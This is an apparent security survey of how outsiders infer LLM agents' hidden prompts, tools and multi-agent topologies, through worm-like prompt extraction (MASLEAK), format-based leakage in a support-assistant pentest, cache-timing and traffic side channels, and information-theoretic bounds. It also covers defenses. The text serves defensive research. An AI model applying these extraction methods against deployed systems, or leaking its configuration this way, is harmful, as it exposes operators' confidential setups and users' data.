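Telling a model to conceal a secret can leave traces in what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while keeping a word secret, and the word never appeared in the text. One model told to hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader smashing furniture. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the right story from two, it succeeded only 42% of the time, significantly less than the 50% expected by chance. Its guesses were therefore still affected by the secret, and an observer who knew this could do better than chance by choosing the story it rejected.

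## Inferring an agent's tools, sub-agents and workflow

Hidden configuration includes the structure of a service as well as its system prompts. The structure covers which tools exist and what parameters they take, how many agents share the work, which agent passes its output to which, and where a router or classifier sits. A router reads each request and decides which agent should handle it. A competitor who recovered the kettle shop's whole system prompt would still not know how these parts fit together. Finding a good structure can take a lot of testing, so rivals may want to copy it. An attacker who knows the structure also knows which agent to target, such as the one that can pay refunds.

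Some of the structure shows in ordinary use. Claims with a photograph take longer to process, which suggests an extra step. Someone watching an agent's encrypted traffic may also be able to recognize the agent. According to *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026), systems with several agents often have to share logs of which agent did what, for billing, monitoring or debugging, and attackers can also work out the router's rules from these logs.

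### The communication graph

Suppose the kettle shop now divides its customer service among five agents. A router reads each message. It sends product questions to a writer, which composes the reply, and claims to an order agent, which looks up the purchase. The order agent passes what it finds to a photo checker and a refund agent. The photo checker passes its verdict to the refund agent, which passes a decision to the writer.

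The kettle shop's agents can be drawn as five dots joined by six arrows. Researchers call this kind of drawing a communication graph or topology. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each dot is an agent, and each arrow shows that one agent can receive messages from another. The kettle shop's arrows point from sender to receiver and never lead back to an earlier agent.

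The graph contains little information. Suppose an outsider knows the order in which the five agents work, and that each agent's output can reach the final reply. The first agent must send its output to at least one of the four later agents, which gives 15 possibilities. The second agent has 7 possibilities, the third has 3 and the fourth has 1, so there are 15 × 7 × 3 × 1 = 315 possible graphs. If all are equally likely, the entropy is about 8.3 bits, less than that of two characters of the staff override code. The graph is hard to infer because the outsider sees only the writer's reply.

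### Getting information out of every agent

*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MASLEAK, an attack that tries to extract the configuration of a whole system of agents: the number of agents, the communication graph, and each agent's system prompt, task instructions and tools. The attacker knows only the system's general purpose, sends messages to the first agent and sees the last agent's output. The attack was inspired by computer worms, and its message has to pass from agent to agent, collecting information from each one.

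They express the chance of learning something from a particular agent as a product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(leak) × P(survive)

To extract information from an agent in a multi-agent system, an attacker's message must reach that agent, the agent must disclose the information, and every later agent must pass it on so that it appears in the final output. Ordinary prompt extraction deals only with the second step. Wang and colleagues adapted four earlier methods to multi-agent systems, and those methods scored between 1% and 9% overall, compared with 74% for MASLEAK.

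Leaking an agent's information is less likely to succeed in a longer chain, because the message and the leaked information must survive more handovers. Suppose six agents work one after another, each handover preserves the message or the leaked information 90% of the time, and an agent that receives the message leaks 90% of the time. To target the third agent, the message must survive two handovers and the leaked information must survive three. The chance of success is 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.9³, or 53%. For the middle agent in a chain of three, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. For any agent in a chain of 12, it is 28%.

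An outsider can compensate for a low success rate by trying again. At 28% per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. But retrying doesn't help if the attempts all fail for the same reason. For example, if one agent in the chain can pass on only a yes or a no, the agents after it never see the leaked text, and the outsider would have to go back to learning one bit at a time.

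In Wang and colleagues' tests, MASLEAK's scores fell gradually as the number of agents rose from three to six. Scores also depended on how the agents were connected. With GPT-4o, overall scores were 90% to 94% on chains, 88% to 91% on systems in which every pair of agents was connected, and 67% to 74% on trees and random graphs. Wang and colleagues attribute the high scores on fully connected systems to the density of connections, which lets the message spread quickly. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), which retested MASLEAK on a recommendation system, found that extra connections add little once the message reaches enough agents.

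*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao et al., 2026) advises designers to use few connections between agents and to keep attackers as far as possible from their targets. This advice comes from research on personal data in agents' memories. A chain has few connections, yet it was the easiest shape for MASLEAK to attack, perhaps because everything follows a single path from the attacker's message to the visible output. Removing connections therefore may not protect a system's configuration from its own customers.

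### What the success rates measure

From tests on 810 synthetic applications, Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 87% for system prompts and task instructions and 92% for system architecture. The 87% corresponds to the results for GPT-4o, the most exposed of the four models tested, and is an average similarity in meaning rather than the share of prompts the attack recovered. Across all four models, the average similarity was 79%.

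| Measure | GPT-4o | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts: similarity in meaning | 0.85 | 0.72–0.78 |
| System prompts: exact text recovered | 72% | 52–60% |
| Task instructions: similarity in meaning | 0.89 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Task instructions: exact text recovered | 80% | 60–67% |
| Tools identified | 57% | 35–71% |
| Number of agents (score from 0 to 1) | 0.99 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Communication graph: similarity (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.87–0.89 |

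The most impressive-looking scores are for architecture, which was also the easiest target. Every test system had between three and six agents, so the number of agents carried at most 2 bits of information. Graph similarity depends on how many dots and arrows someone would have to add or remove to turn the recovered graph into the true one, as a fraction of the maximum. If an outsider guesses that the kettle shop's five agents simply work one after another, the guess misses two of the six arrows. If the maximum means deleting the whole guess (five dots and four arrows) and building the true graph (five dots and six arrows), that is 2 changes out of 20, a similarity of 0.90. A recovered graph can therefore score 0.90 while missing a third of the arrows.

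Tools were harder to recover, and the test may still have overstated the attack's success. Wang and colleagues matched the tool names that agents disclosed to the closest of the 21 tools used to build the systems, a list an outsider would not normally have. The score also measures only whether the attack identified the right tool, and a competitor or attacker may also need the parameters. Because an agent can invent a tool that doesn't exist, the researchers combined the results of several attempts. When the attack got information out, it identified the tools correctly at least 93% of the time. Most failures therefore came from getting nothing back, which misleads an outsider less than a plausible but false answer.

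Wang and colleagues also tested 20 applications on two platforms people use in practice. Ten were public examples for CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, which the researchers ran on their own computers. The other ten ran on ByteDance's Coze. Coze hides the configuration of existing applications, so the researchers could not check the results of an attack on them and recruited PhD students to design new ones. MASLEAK's overall scores averaged 79% on CrewAI and 81% on Coze, but ranged from 23% for a screenplay writer to 100% for a financial planner. MASLEAK extracted most of the prompts but none of the tools from two CrewAI applications.

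The platforms were real, but none of the 20 applications was a commercial product whose owner was trying to protect it. One program generated all 810 synthetic systems, for 30 tasks in software, finance and medicine, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Their agents passed text to one another along fixed routes. A deployed system may have ordinary code between its agents that passes on only an order number or a price, so the leaked text would not get through. Some systems also change their structure as they work, and *Agent Harness Distillation* (2026) describes these temporary structures as much harder to recover than fixed ones.

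The four models date from 2024, so MASLEAK's figures are weak evidence of how often current models would leak. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) provides newer evidence on a narrower point, from tests of CrewAI teams that visited attacker-controlled websites. Teams running on Claude 4.6 resisted the attack better than those on three other models, but in two of the test conditions an agent disclosed its assigned role in every run.

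### A support assistant that revealed its workings

A case from November 2026 comes closer to a real deployment. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorized test by the security company Quarkslab on the pre-release version of a client's customer-support assistant. The testers made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant for information about itself in various ways, and all failed. The assistant never revealed its system prompt.

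The assistant did reveal much of the rest of its configuration once the testers influenced the format of its replies instead of asking about its instructions. When it replied with structured data rather than prose, the replies included the router and its agents, the tools and the arguments of each call, and the safety classifier's output. They also included retrieved documents with their metadata, some of which were internal procedures written for support staff. The testers already knew that the client used the LangChain software framework because the assistant's replies contained LangChain identifiers.

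The guardrail was an instruction in the system prompt, and El Yadini explains that such a guardrail checks only the question. It recognized questions about the assistant, but a request about format is not obviously one of those, even when the answer contains hidden information. El Yadini therefore considers output filtering the only reliable fix, and does not blame LangChain. A program that checks every reply before it leaves the server can remove tool arguments, metadata and classifier results whatever the customer typed.

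This reasoning is sound for structured data, which a program can recognize by its form. But an agent could also reveal the same information in a sentence, and the filters in the 2024 competition often missed secrets in unfamiliar forms. An operator can rely less on the filter by giving the agent that writes replies less information. If the kettle shop's reply writer receives only the refund decision, it can't disclose the photo checker's fraud score.

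One test on one assistant doesn't show how common the weakness is, but the testers repeated promising attempts in fresh sessions until they worked reliably, so the leak is unlikely to have been a single lucky reply. For confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates it on a copy built for an invented health insurer, with a router, five agents and four tools. The copy uses GPT-4.1-mini because Quarkslab did not know the client's model. El Yadini notes that the copy is simpler than the original and doesn't show how often the real attempts succeeded.

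### Inferring connections from what agents write

An outsider who sees several agents' work may be able to infer the communication graph even if no agent describes it, because an agent that has read another's output tends to write something related to it. *CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this tendency to infer connections. Its attack induces the final reply to include the earlier agents' work, then measures how closely each pair of texts is related. The attack does not need to ask about the agents' identities. Keyword filters easily stop such questions, according to *WebWeaver* (2026).

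The main complication is that the agents all work on the same task, often with the same model, so their texts are similar even if they never communicate. Wu and colleagues trained their method to separate this similarity from the similarity that suggests a connection. Its average AUC was 0.87, where AUC is the probability that the method scores a real connection higher than a nonexistent one. Without this separation, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.63.

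The best result, 0.99, came from a set of school math problems, where the systems had about three agents and three connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that simpler graphs are easier to infer. But three agents in a known order have only three possible connections, so these systems had nearly all of them. An observer could have done very well by assuming that every agent passed its work to all the later ones.

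### Hiding the graph behind a false one

*Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a defense called MIRAGE. The agents keep using their real connections, but the text an outsider can see suggests different ones.

MIRAGE begins by designing a false graph with the same agents in the same order. Every agent must still have a route to the final reply, so that the graph looks plausible, and the false graph must differ enough from the true one. He and colleagues measure the difference as

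ρ = 1 − (arrows in both graphs) / (arrows in either graph)

At the kettle shop, a false graph might hide the arrows from the order agent to the photo checker and the refund agent, and from the router to the writer. It might also add arrows from the router to the photo checker and from the order agent to the writer. The true and false graphs would then share three of the eight arrows that appear in at least one of them, so ρ is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. An outsider would wrongly conclude that the photo checker works from the customer's message alone.

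A language model makes the false arrows believable by writing material that makes one agent's work appear to draw on another's. MIRAGE hides a real arrow by paraphrasing the receiving agent's text several ways and picking a version that keeps the meaning but shows less dependence on the hidden source. Only the outward-facing text changes, and the agents still use the original.

He and colleagues tested MIRAGE against CIA. The table shows CIA's AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, for one of the three methods they used to design the systems. The figures without a defense come from Wu and colleagues' own tests of the same method and tasks. The simple defenses warn the agents about malicious instructions or mark off the user's text.

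| Task | No defense | Simple defenses | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.83 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.67 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 0.86 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.64 |
| School math (SVAMP) | 0.86 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.64 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.76 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.68 |

MIRAGE removed between about 30% and 60% of the attack's advantage over guessing, so it makes the graph harder to infer but doesn't fully hide it. He and colleagues report only minor changes in the accuracy of the systems' answers, though accuracy suffered more when the false graph differed more from the true one. The defense also requires extra computation. Additional paraphrases helped little beyond about five per agent. With five per agent, the kettle shop would generate 25 paraphrases and two pieces of false evidence for each request, on top of its five agents' normal work.

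CIA was designed before MIRAGE and does not look for false connections, so the experiments don't show how well MIRAGE works against an observer who knows about it. Such an observer would know that the visible graph is not the true one. If the operator required the two graphs to have no arrows in common, the observer could rule out every visible arrow. He and colleagues try to preserve uncertainty by choosing the false graph from a set of plausible alternatives, but the protection depends on how many candidates for the true graph remain after the observer accounts for the defense.

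Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) also object in *Illusion* that MIRAGE works only if the operator controls everything the observer sees, and that real messages between agents may leak by another route. Their defense, published in November 2026, sends fake messages between agents that have no real connection, so a leaked record contains both real and fake messages. It reduced CIA's F1 score for individual connections, which penalizes both missed and invented ones, from above 0.87 to 0.62. Three fake connections added about 1,000 tokens. In 16 of 18 settings, the researchers showed that accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. In the other two, it fell by about two points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than five.

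Cheung and colleagues tested observers who know about the defense and try to delete the fake messages before inferring the graph. One observer used a language model to find the fakes, while the other knew exactly how many there were and removed the messages least related to the task. Both also deleted many real messages, and the F1 score fell from 0.63 without filtering to about 0.50. Both filters judged messages by their content, and the researchers leave tests against stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

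## What response times and network traffic reveal

Before the kettle shop's agent can start replying, the model has to process all the text in front of the customer's message, including the system prompt and tool schemas. Much of this text is the same for every customer, so the company running the model can save time and money by storing the results in a prefix cache and reusing them. The delay before the first word then depends on what other people have recently sent, and an outsider may be able to measure that delay.

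### How a prefix cache becomes an oracle

For each input token, a language model computes keys and values, lists of numbers that it uses to process later tokens. In the models behind nearly all chatbots, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can therefore reuse the keys and values for those tokens without changing the reply, but it has to compute new ones from the first token that differs.

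Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated how much time this saves. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. For a model with 7 billion parameters on a graphics chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second, that comes to

time per token = (2 × 7 × 10⁹) / (312 × 10¹²) seconds ≈ 0.045 milliseconds

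Loading the cached result takes less than a hundredth as long as computing it again. For a 1,000-token prompt, this saves about 45 milliseconds. That is 1,500 times the smallest difference that Crosby and colleagues' simulated attacker could detect over the Internet, though delays inside a busy model server can still hide the time saved.

If different users share the cache, a fast first word suggests that someone recently sent the same opening text. An outsider could use this to test a guess at the kettle shop's system prompt, because the shop's own traffic keeps the real prompt in the cache. The outsider needs an account that can send text directly to the same model, because the shop's program puts the real prompt in front of every message sent through its chat window. The provider must also let the two accounts share a cache.

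Even then, a slow reply would not prove the guess wrong. The stored text may have expired, since Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes for managed agents. The outsider may also have tried the wrong model, because each model has its own cache, according to the *Prompt caching* page for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

Response times can also reveal the provider's caching policy and sometimes the type of model. A shared cache contains text from users' messages as well. If a reply is fast because another user's message began with the same name and medical complaint, the outsider learns about a patient, not about the agent's configuration.

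### The laboratory attacks of 2024

Song and colleagues recovered the beginnings of system prompts one token at a time, rather than only testing complete guesses. They built a chatbot on their own server, using software that shared its cache between users. Their attacker could talk to the chatbot and send text directly to the model behind it. A second language model, trained on similar prompts, proposed the next token, and the attacker used the response time to check whether the proposal was right.

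With a single measurement per token, the true positive rate was 88% and the false positive rate was 10%. With ten measurements, the true positive rate rose to 99% and the false positive rate fell to 0.3%. Recovering each token took an average of 5.6 guesses and 111 queries.

Despite this accuracy, the attack recovered little text. Song and colleagues tried it on 200 hidden prompts, and even the most successful 100 yielded an average of fewer than 12 tokens, about one short sentence. The best result was 81 tokens, after 10,260 queries. The main limit was the second model's ability to propose the right token, even though it was trained on prompts from the same collection as the hidden ones. System prompts often open with a generic description of a role, so a rival who recovered only the first sentence would have learned little about the shop's refund rules.

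In another experiment, Song and colleagues used response times to infer whether other users had asked similar questions. Some services use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns them when a later question has a similar meaning. A stored answer arrives in milliseconds, while a new one can take seconds. The researchers could tell the two apart with 81.4% accuracy from one trial and 95.4% from five.

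### An audit of 17 commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers shared caches between customers. In September and early October 2024, they sent 17 providers prompts made of thousands of random letters. For some prompts, one account sent the text first, then another account sent text with the same beginning. If the accounts shared a cache, the second request should tend to be faster. For comparison, they timed new prompts, which could not be in any cache.

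They compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of replies that arrived within t seconds. The test looks for the largest gap between the two groups:

D = max over t of [F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)]

If 80% of the repeated prompts get a reply within 0.4 seconds and only 40% of the new ones do, the gap at that point is 0.4. With 250 response times in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least D with a probability of roughly e^(−250D²). Gu and colleagues required this probability to be below one in 100 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 and makes false accusations very unlikely.

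Response times revealed caching at eight of the 17 providers tested, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. OpenAI was one of the seven because of an embedding model. For the OpenAI and Anthropic chat models tested, only accounts in the same organization shared a cache, as both companies' documentation stated.

The test could miss a cache. DeepSeek had announced prompt caching, and its replies reported how many tokens came from the cache, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its response times. Some of the nine providers where the test did not detect caching may therefore have been using it.

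Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model, assuming it was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), had to be a decoder, which OpenAI had not published. In a decoder, the computation for each token depends only on earlier tokens. The model was faster even when only the beginning of a text matched an earlier one. An encoder could not have reused the stored results for that beginning, because its computation for each token depends on the whole text, including the new ending. Separating customers' caches would not have hidden this, because one customer can run the test alone. The provider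 would have to turn off caching or delay the faster replies. Delaying them would still save computing, but customers would get no benefit in speed.

Gu and colleagues could not extract another user's prompt token by token because they could not reliably detect one additional matching token. Repeating the measurement didn't solve the problem. The timing attacks on web servers could average out noise because their requests left the system unchanged. Here, each test can add the guessed text to the cache, so a later fast reply may only show that the outsider had already sent that text. Song and colleagues avoided this on their own server by removing old cache entries between measurements. Gu and colleagues thought token-by-token extraction was unlikely to be a practical threat at the time, but did not rule out better attacks.

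### Gateways and the boundaries between customers

Separating customers by account protects them only if each customer has their own account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) examined requests sent through OpenRouter, the forwarding service that the JustAsk and Nevan researchers used. By default, OpenRouter passes its users' requests to a provider under its own credentials, so the provider treats thousands of unrelated people as one organization.

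Fahey tested one model from each of three providers in November and December 2025, using the same statistical test and threshold as Gu and colleagues. Some providers report the number of cached tokens with each reply, so a tester can detect a match without measuring response times.

| Provider | Two accounts with the provider | Two OpenRouter users, default setting | Two OpenRouter users with their own provider keys |
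|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported in all tests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in response times | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported in 4.8% of tests | No sharing detected |

The OpenAI figure is about 12 of 250 requests, far below Fahey's criterion for detecting a shared cache from these reports, which was more than half. But the prompts were random letters that nobody else would have sent, so even 12 matches are hard to explain unless some sharing occurred. At Groq, the response times alone did not pass the threshold, but the token counts showed that every test had reused stored text.

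Fahey's experiment shows that an outsider who correctly guessed a long prompt might be able to confirm the guess. Fahey also warns that an attacker could reconstruct the system prompts of applications built on OpenRouter. The experiment does not show this, because it tested only prompt beginnings that Fahey already knew, and Gu and colleagues had failed at token-by-token extraction. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but the paper mentions no fix.

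Providers now draw the boundary in different places. The table follows Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*.

| Service | Who can share a prefix cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organization |
| Anthropic | Users in the same workspace, a division of an organization |
| Azure OpenAI | Users under the same subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of the same account |
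| Google Vertex AI | Users in the same project |
| vLLM, open-source software for running models | Everyone, unless the operator turns on isolation |

Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* confirms that, for the Claude models Google Cloud offers, one project cannot use another's cache. vLLM's developers added optional cache isolation after a public vulnerability report about shared caches.

These rules stop a rival with a separate account from testing guesses at the kettle shop's prompt. They protect the shop's customers from one another less well, because all their messages reach the provider through the shop's account, much as OpenRouter's users share one set of credentials. If the shop's program puts a customer's name near the start of the input, another customer could in principle use response times to confirm a guess at that name.

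### When the difference is large enough to measure

Whether an outsider can use a shared cache also depends on the system. On servers they controlled, Pennas and colleagues found that longer shared beginnings and larger models made the difference in response time easier to see, because the cache saved more work. With a model of half a billion parameters, the difference was negligible. A faster graphics chip reduced the difference by recomputing the text more quickly. Heavy load could hide it, because requests spent most of their time in a queue.

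They measured how hard it is to distinguish the two cases by the overlap between the distributions of response times. If f_hit and f_miss describe how likely each response time is with and without stored text, then

overlap = ∫ min(f_hit(t), f_miss(t)) dt

An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means a single response time is always enough to tell the two cases apart. When both cases are equally common, the best guess from one measurement is right with probability 1 − overlap/2. An overlap of 60%, for example, limits an observer to 70% accuracy per measurement.

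The simplest protection is to give every user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep much of the speed advantage of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Pennas and colleagues are less optimistic and cite earlier research in which up to 30% of requests shared a beginning with another user's. How much speed is lost also depends on how the provider separates the caches. If it separates them by account, an operator whose customers all use one account can still reuse its cached system prompt for all of them.

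Pennas and colleagues designed CacheSolidarity to keep more of the cache sharing between users. It records who created each cache entry and, when a second user's request matches part of a stored prompt, flags the shared part. Later users can still reuse the flagged part, but not another user's text beyond it. For example, if many requests contain the same form letter followed by different names, everyone can reuse the stored letter, but someone testing one name after another soon stops getting faster replies for correct guesses.

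The system does not protect the first entry in the cache, because there is nothing before it to flag. It also can't stop an attacker who guesses correctly on the first attempt, before anyone else's request has triggered a flag. In tests on real prompts, it protected about 96% of those that contained private information. That figure understates how much the first-attempt gap matters for configuration, because an outsider who already has a complete copy of a system prompt needs only one attempt to test it.

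Compared with giving each user a separate cache, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more stored text and cut the delay before the first word by up to 30%. Its average performance was within 5% to 10% of that of an unprotected cache. Pennas and colleagues built the test workloads themselves, with ten users sending 100 requests each, so the savings for a real service will depend on how much text its customers share.

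To save more time, CacheSolidarity can turn itself off when the overlap is high. In a ten-minute test with one model, no attack succeeded if the protection stayed on whenever the overlap was below about 60%. This result is useful for choosing a threshold, but the test used only one simulated attacker, and others might handle noise better. Pennas and colleagues recommend complete isolation where even a small leak is unacceptable.

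### What encrypted traffic shows to an eavesdropper

An eavesdropper, such as someone running a café's Wi-Fi network, has only the size and timing of other people's encrypted messages to work with and can't question the agent as a customer can.

Modern encryption hardly changes the length of a message. If C is a small fixed overhead, then

length of encrypted data = length of original data + C

The encryption methods that replaced CBC need no padding, which removes the padding oracle but leaves the exact length of the data visible. Chatbots often send each token as soon as the model produces it, so packet sizes can reveal the lengths of successive pieces of text. Agents also leave larger traces. A web search may produce one burst of data for the results and another for the summary, while an image appears as a long wait followed by a large transfer. An eavesdropper may therefore learn which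 kinds of tools an agent uses, and roughly in what order, without learning the tools' names or instructions.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to identify individual agents. They selected 50 popular apps from OpenAI's GPT Store and automated conversations that used each app's main functions. Their system, AgentPrint, divides the traffic into short intervals, counts the packets and bytes in each direction, and passes the counts to a neural network trained to recognize the apps.

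AgentPrint's F1 score was 0.866. F1 combines precision, the share of identifications that are correct, with recall, the share of an app's conversations that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.834 would score 0.866. The reported figure is an average over the 50 apps. Every conversation in the test involved one of these apps, and the eavesdropper could see all related traffic, including images and pages loaded from other sites. When the eavesdropper could see only the traffic between the user and OpenAI, the score was 0.82. When the test also included apps outside the 50, the scores were 0.85 with all related traffic and 0.81 with only the traffic between the user and OpenAI.

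These results probably overstate how well the method would work on arbitrary agents. The researchers excluded apps that behaved like the ordinary chatbot, discarded short text-only conversations, and assumed the user was doing nothing else online. The wider test included only 166 other apps, while users had created about 755,000 by October 2024. But an eavesdropper interested in a few distinctive agents would not need to recognize the others.

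Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. The correct occupational group was among the top three guesses for 69.1% of 49 real participants. The researchers asked these participants to rank the apps they would use at work, then simulated errors in identifying those apps, rather than capturing the participants' traffic.

AgentPrint also assumes that the eavesdropper knows when a conversation with an agent begins. This is fairly easy to tell when everyone uses one well-known website. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* that it is harder on a company network, where an agent's connection may go through a delivery network that unrelated services also use, or through an intermediary with an uninformative name. A model running on the user's own computer may produce no outside traffic. Canale and Soulis also tested "behavioral twins",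 programs that act like an agent but connect to a service without AI. Two rules based only on a computer's processes and connections misclassified every twin as an agent, so activity that looks like an agent's may have another cause. This doesn't contradict AgentPrint, because the rules did not analyze packet sizes.

### Whisper Leak and the limits of its precision

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied what an eavesdropper can learn about the user's question. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and collected the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to recognize the topic from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

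For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier's average precision was above 97%. Average precision summarizes how often the conversations a classifier flags are real targets as it tries to catch more of them. The lowest scores ranged from 71% to 84% and included those for Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini models. Gemini sent many tokens together, which gives an eavesdropper less detail, but grouping tokens did not protect every model that used it.

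McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching up to 20% of those conversations. But for four of these models, catching half of the conversations lowered the projected precision to 10.5%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce that figure:

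0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 0.105

The 100% figures therefore seem to depend on the test producing no false alarms, but a test of that size is too small to show how many would occur among 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The leak is real, but the evidence does not show that an eavesdropper could monitor a large population with almost no errors.

Researchers tested three defenses on versions of GPT-4o mini. Adding random-length data to each packet reduced the attack's average precision from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled traffic. The researchers chose this model for their summary because it was especially vulnerable and responded poorly to the defenses. Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models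 they tested.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had tested the 28 models. The scores therefore describe those services before the fixes. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several did not respond to repeated messages.

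## How many bits can leak, per query and in total

A refusal, a delay before the first word and a system prompt copied into the reply all reduce an outsider's uncertainty about an agent's configuration, but by very different amounts. Information theory measures these reductions in bits and gives the minimum number of queries an outsider needs to learn the configuration. This minimum is informative when a system has only a few possible reactions, such as paying a claim or passing it to staff, but much less so when it writes free text.

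### Mutual information and capacity

Let S be the secret and O everything the outsider observes after one query. H(S) is the outsider's uncertainty before the query, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

A query's average leakage is the mutual information between the secret and the system's reaction. If the system always reacts the same way to the same query and secret, the mutual information equals the entropy of the reaction, because only the secret can make the reaction vary.

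When an outsider starts looking for the kettle shop's refund limit, a claim for $225 splits the 16 possible values in half and reveals 1 bit. A claim for $50 is within the limit for 15 of the 16, so the shop will almost certainly pay, and its reaction reveals only 0.34 bits on average. A query's leakage also depends on what the outsider already knows. For example, repeating the $225 claim reveals nothing new.

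The capacity of a communication channel is the largest mutual information that it allows. In this setting, let C be the most that one query can leak on average, whichever query the outsider chooses and whatever the outsider already knows. A reliable yes-or-no reaction has a capacity of 1 bit. If the reaction is misleading with probability p, the capacity falls to

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

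which is 0.119 bits when 30% of reactions are misleading and 0.007 bits when 45% are.

### The minimum number of queries

Suppose the secret has K equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ K. Each query removes at most C bits of uncertainty on average, so at least log₂ K − nC bits remain after n queries. (This assumes that the random variation in each reply is independent of the variation in earlier ones.)

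The outsider now guesses the secret and is wrong with probability e. Imagine that someone who knows the secret then corrects the guess. Stating whether it was right takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, naming the true value takes at most another log₂ K bits, but this happens only a fraction e of the time. The outsider's average remaining uncertainty therefore can't have been more than 1 + e log₂ K. This result is known as Fano's inequality. Combining it with the earlier expression gives

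log₂ K − nC ≤ 1 + e log₂ K

and therefore

n ≥ ((1 − e) log₂ K − 1) / C

For the shop's 35.7-bit override code, with reliable yes-or-no reactions and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives a minimum of 35 queries, compared with 36 for perfect halving.

The true number can also be far higher than the minimum. A login page that accepts or rejects complete codes has a capacity of 1 bit too, because someone who had narrowed the code down to two candidates would learn a full bit by trying one of them. The formula therefore gives the same minimum of 35 queries, although someone starting with no information could need 56.8 billion. An attack needs at least the minimum number of queries, but allowing that many doesn't mean that an attack exists.

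### Counting the possible reactions

Counting gives a simpler limit. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) represents an attack as a tree. Each query sorts the remaining candidate secrets into groups, one for each possible reaction, and the system's reaction shows which group contains the secret. If there are r possible reactions, one query creates at most r groups, two queries at most r², and n queries at most rⁿ. An outsider can't tell apart two secrets in the same group, so n adaptive queries distinguish at most rⁿ secrets.

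In one small example, the secret is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the attacker can ask whether it is 1, at most 2, or at most 3. Asking first whether it is at most 2 leaves two candidates, and the attacker can then pick the question that separates them. Two queries is the minimum for distinguishing four secrets when each query has two possible reactions. An attacker who had to choose the questions in advance would need all three, because any two would leave one pair of secrets indistinguishable.

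Phan, Bang and colleagues use the same idea in *Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* to bound leakage in bits. The leakage over several queries is at most the logarithm of the number of different sequences of reactions. In their example, the secret is a number from 1 to 6. An attacker asks whether it is at least 4, then whether it is at least 5 if the answer was yes, or at least 3 if it was no. There are four possible sequences, so at most 2 bits leak. The average is 1.92 bits because the sequences split the numbers into groups of different sizes: {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}.

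Both models assume that the attacker knows exactly how the system works and makes no measurement errors. An outsider questioning a company's agent has neither advantage. The limits still apply, since someone who knows less can't learn more from the same reactions, but an outsider may not be able to carry out the attacks that reach them.

Even well-understood attacks can use more queries than the theoretical minimum. Vaudenay's padding attack takes about 2,048 queries to recover a 16-byte block, while the counting argument gives a minimum of 128.

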